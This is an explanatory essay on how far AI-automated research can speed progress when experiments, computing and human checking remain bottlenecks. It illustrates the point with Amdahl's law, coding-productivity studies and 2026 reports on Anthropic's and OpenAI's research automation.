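Simulation can replace some experiments. Finding the shape of a protein in a laboratory can take months or years, while DeepMind's program AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes. But AlphaFold can do this because it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over roughly half a century. Nobody has comparable data on how a whole human body responds to an untested drug, so a simulation of that response could easily miss an important side effect.

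More laboratories help when experiments don't depend on one another. A thousand robots can grow a thousand cell cultures in the time it takes to grow one, but they can't finish a five-year trial in less than five years. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting to see who survives. They must first show that the sign predicts survival, which requires data from at least one group of patients followed for the full five years. After that, trials of similar drugs could be shorter. Experiments can therefore limit the first success in a field much more than later ones.

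### The slow corporation

AI research doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, but its experiments need a lot of computing. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who write about the future of AI, proposed a thought experiment about whether this would hold back automated researchers. In it, an AI company's staff have only a week to do their research instead of a year, but they have about fifty times as many chips, so they can do as much computing in total. Most people would expect this slow company to achieve far less than an ordinary one. If slowing researchers down reduces progress that much, perhaps speeding them up would increase it a lot.

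The argument is good evidence that researchers' time matters today, but weaker evidence about what would happen if they had fifty times as much of it, because losing something essential can do more harm than having extra does good. For example, a baker who has hardly any flour can make very little bread, but a baker with only one oven would gain little from a warehouse full of flour because the oven limits how much they can bake.

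Whether the comparison works depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe a partial replacement with a formula such as

progress = Tᵃ × E¹⁻ᵃ,

where T is the amount of thinking, E the amount of experimenting, and a lies between 0 and 1. If a is one half, fifty times less thinking reduces progress by a factor of seven, and fifty times more increases it by the same factor. Amdahl's law assumes no replacement at all. If thinking and experimenting each take half the time, making thought fifty times slower makes the project about 25 times slower, but making it fifty times faster doesn't quite double its speed.

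Both formulas match the intuition about the slow corporation, but they give very different results for a fast one. The first is probably more accurate for small experiments, because a researcher with more time can find mistakes before starting a run, stop a failing run early, or answer the question with a smaller model. Amdahl's law fits better when only a full-sized training run will show whether an idea works.

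### What sped up in 2026

These predictions are easiest to check in software, because AI systems already write so much of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

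These numbers are consistent with Amdahl's law. If writing code became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30 per cent if coding was about 36 per cent of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, reviewing code or finding out what users want. But the 180 per cent increase used here is the top of a range, and more activity isn't the same as faster work, since people may use AI to write code they would not otherwise have written. The flat downloads suggest another limit that more code can't remove, which is how much new software people want.

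Tasks with a quick, reliable test have sped up much more. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI helped rewrite in another programming language in under two weeks. Unlike a new product, the rewrite had an existing version that defined what it should do, so a computer could do much of the checking.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work.

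This is a rapid change in who does the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose the 26 per cent had previously taken up 26 per cent of a project's time and now took none. The project would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher if Claude also speeds up the other 74 per cent, or lower if people spend a long time checking its results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A task that needs intervention can stop until someone is available, and a system that works a hundred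 times as fast will then spend most of its time waiting. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have made a real contribution by noticing something the group had missed. But if the group's account is right, the discovery also depended on four years of human research, so AI did not make it from scratch in a few days. To tell how much time Claude saved, outsiders would need to know which ideas the group already had, what Claude added, and which experiments confirmed it.
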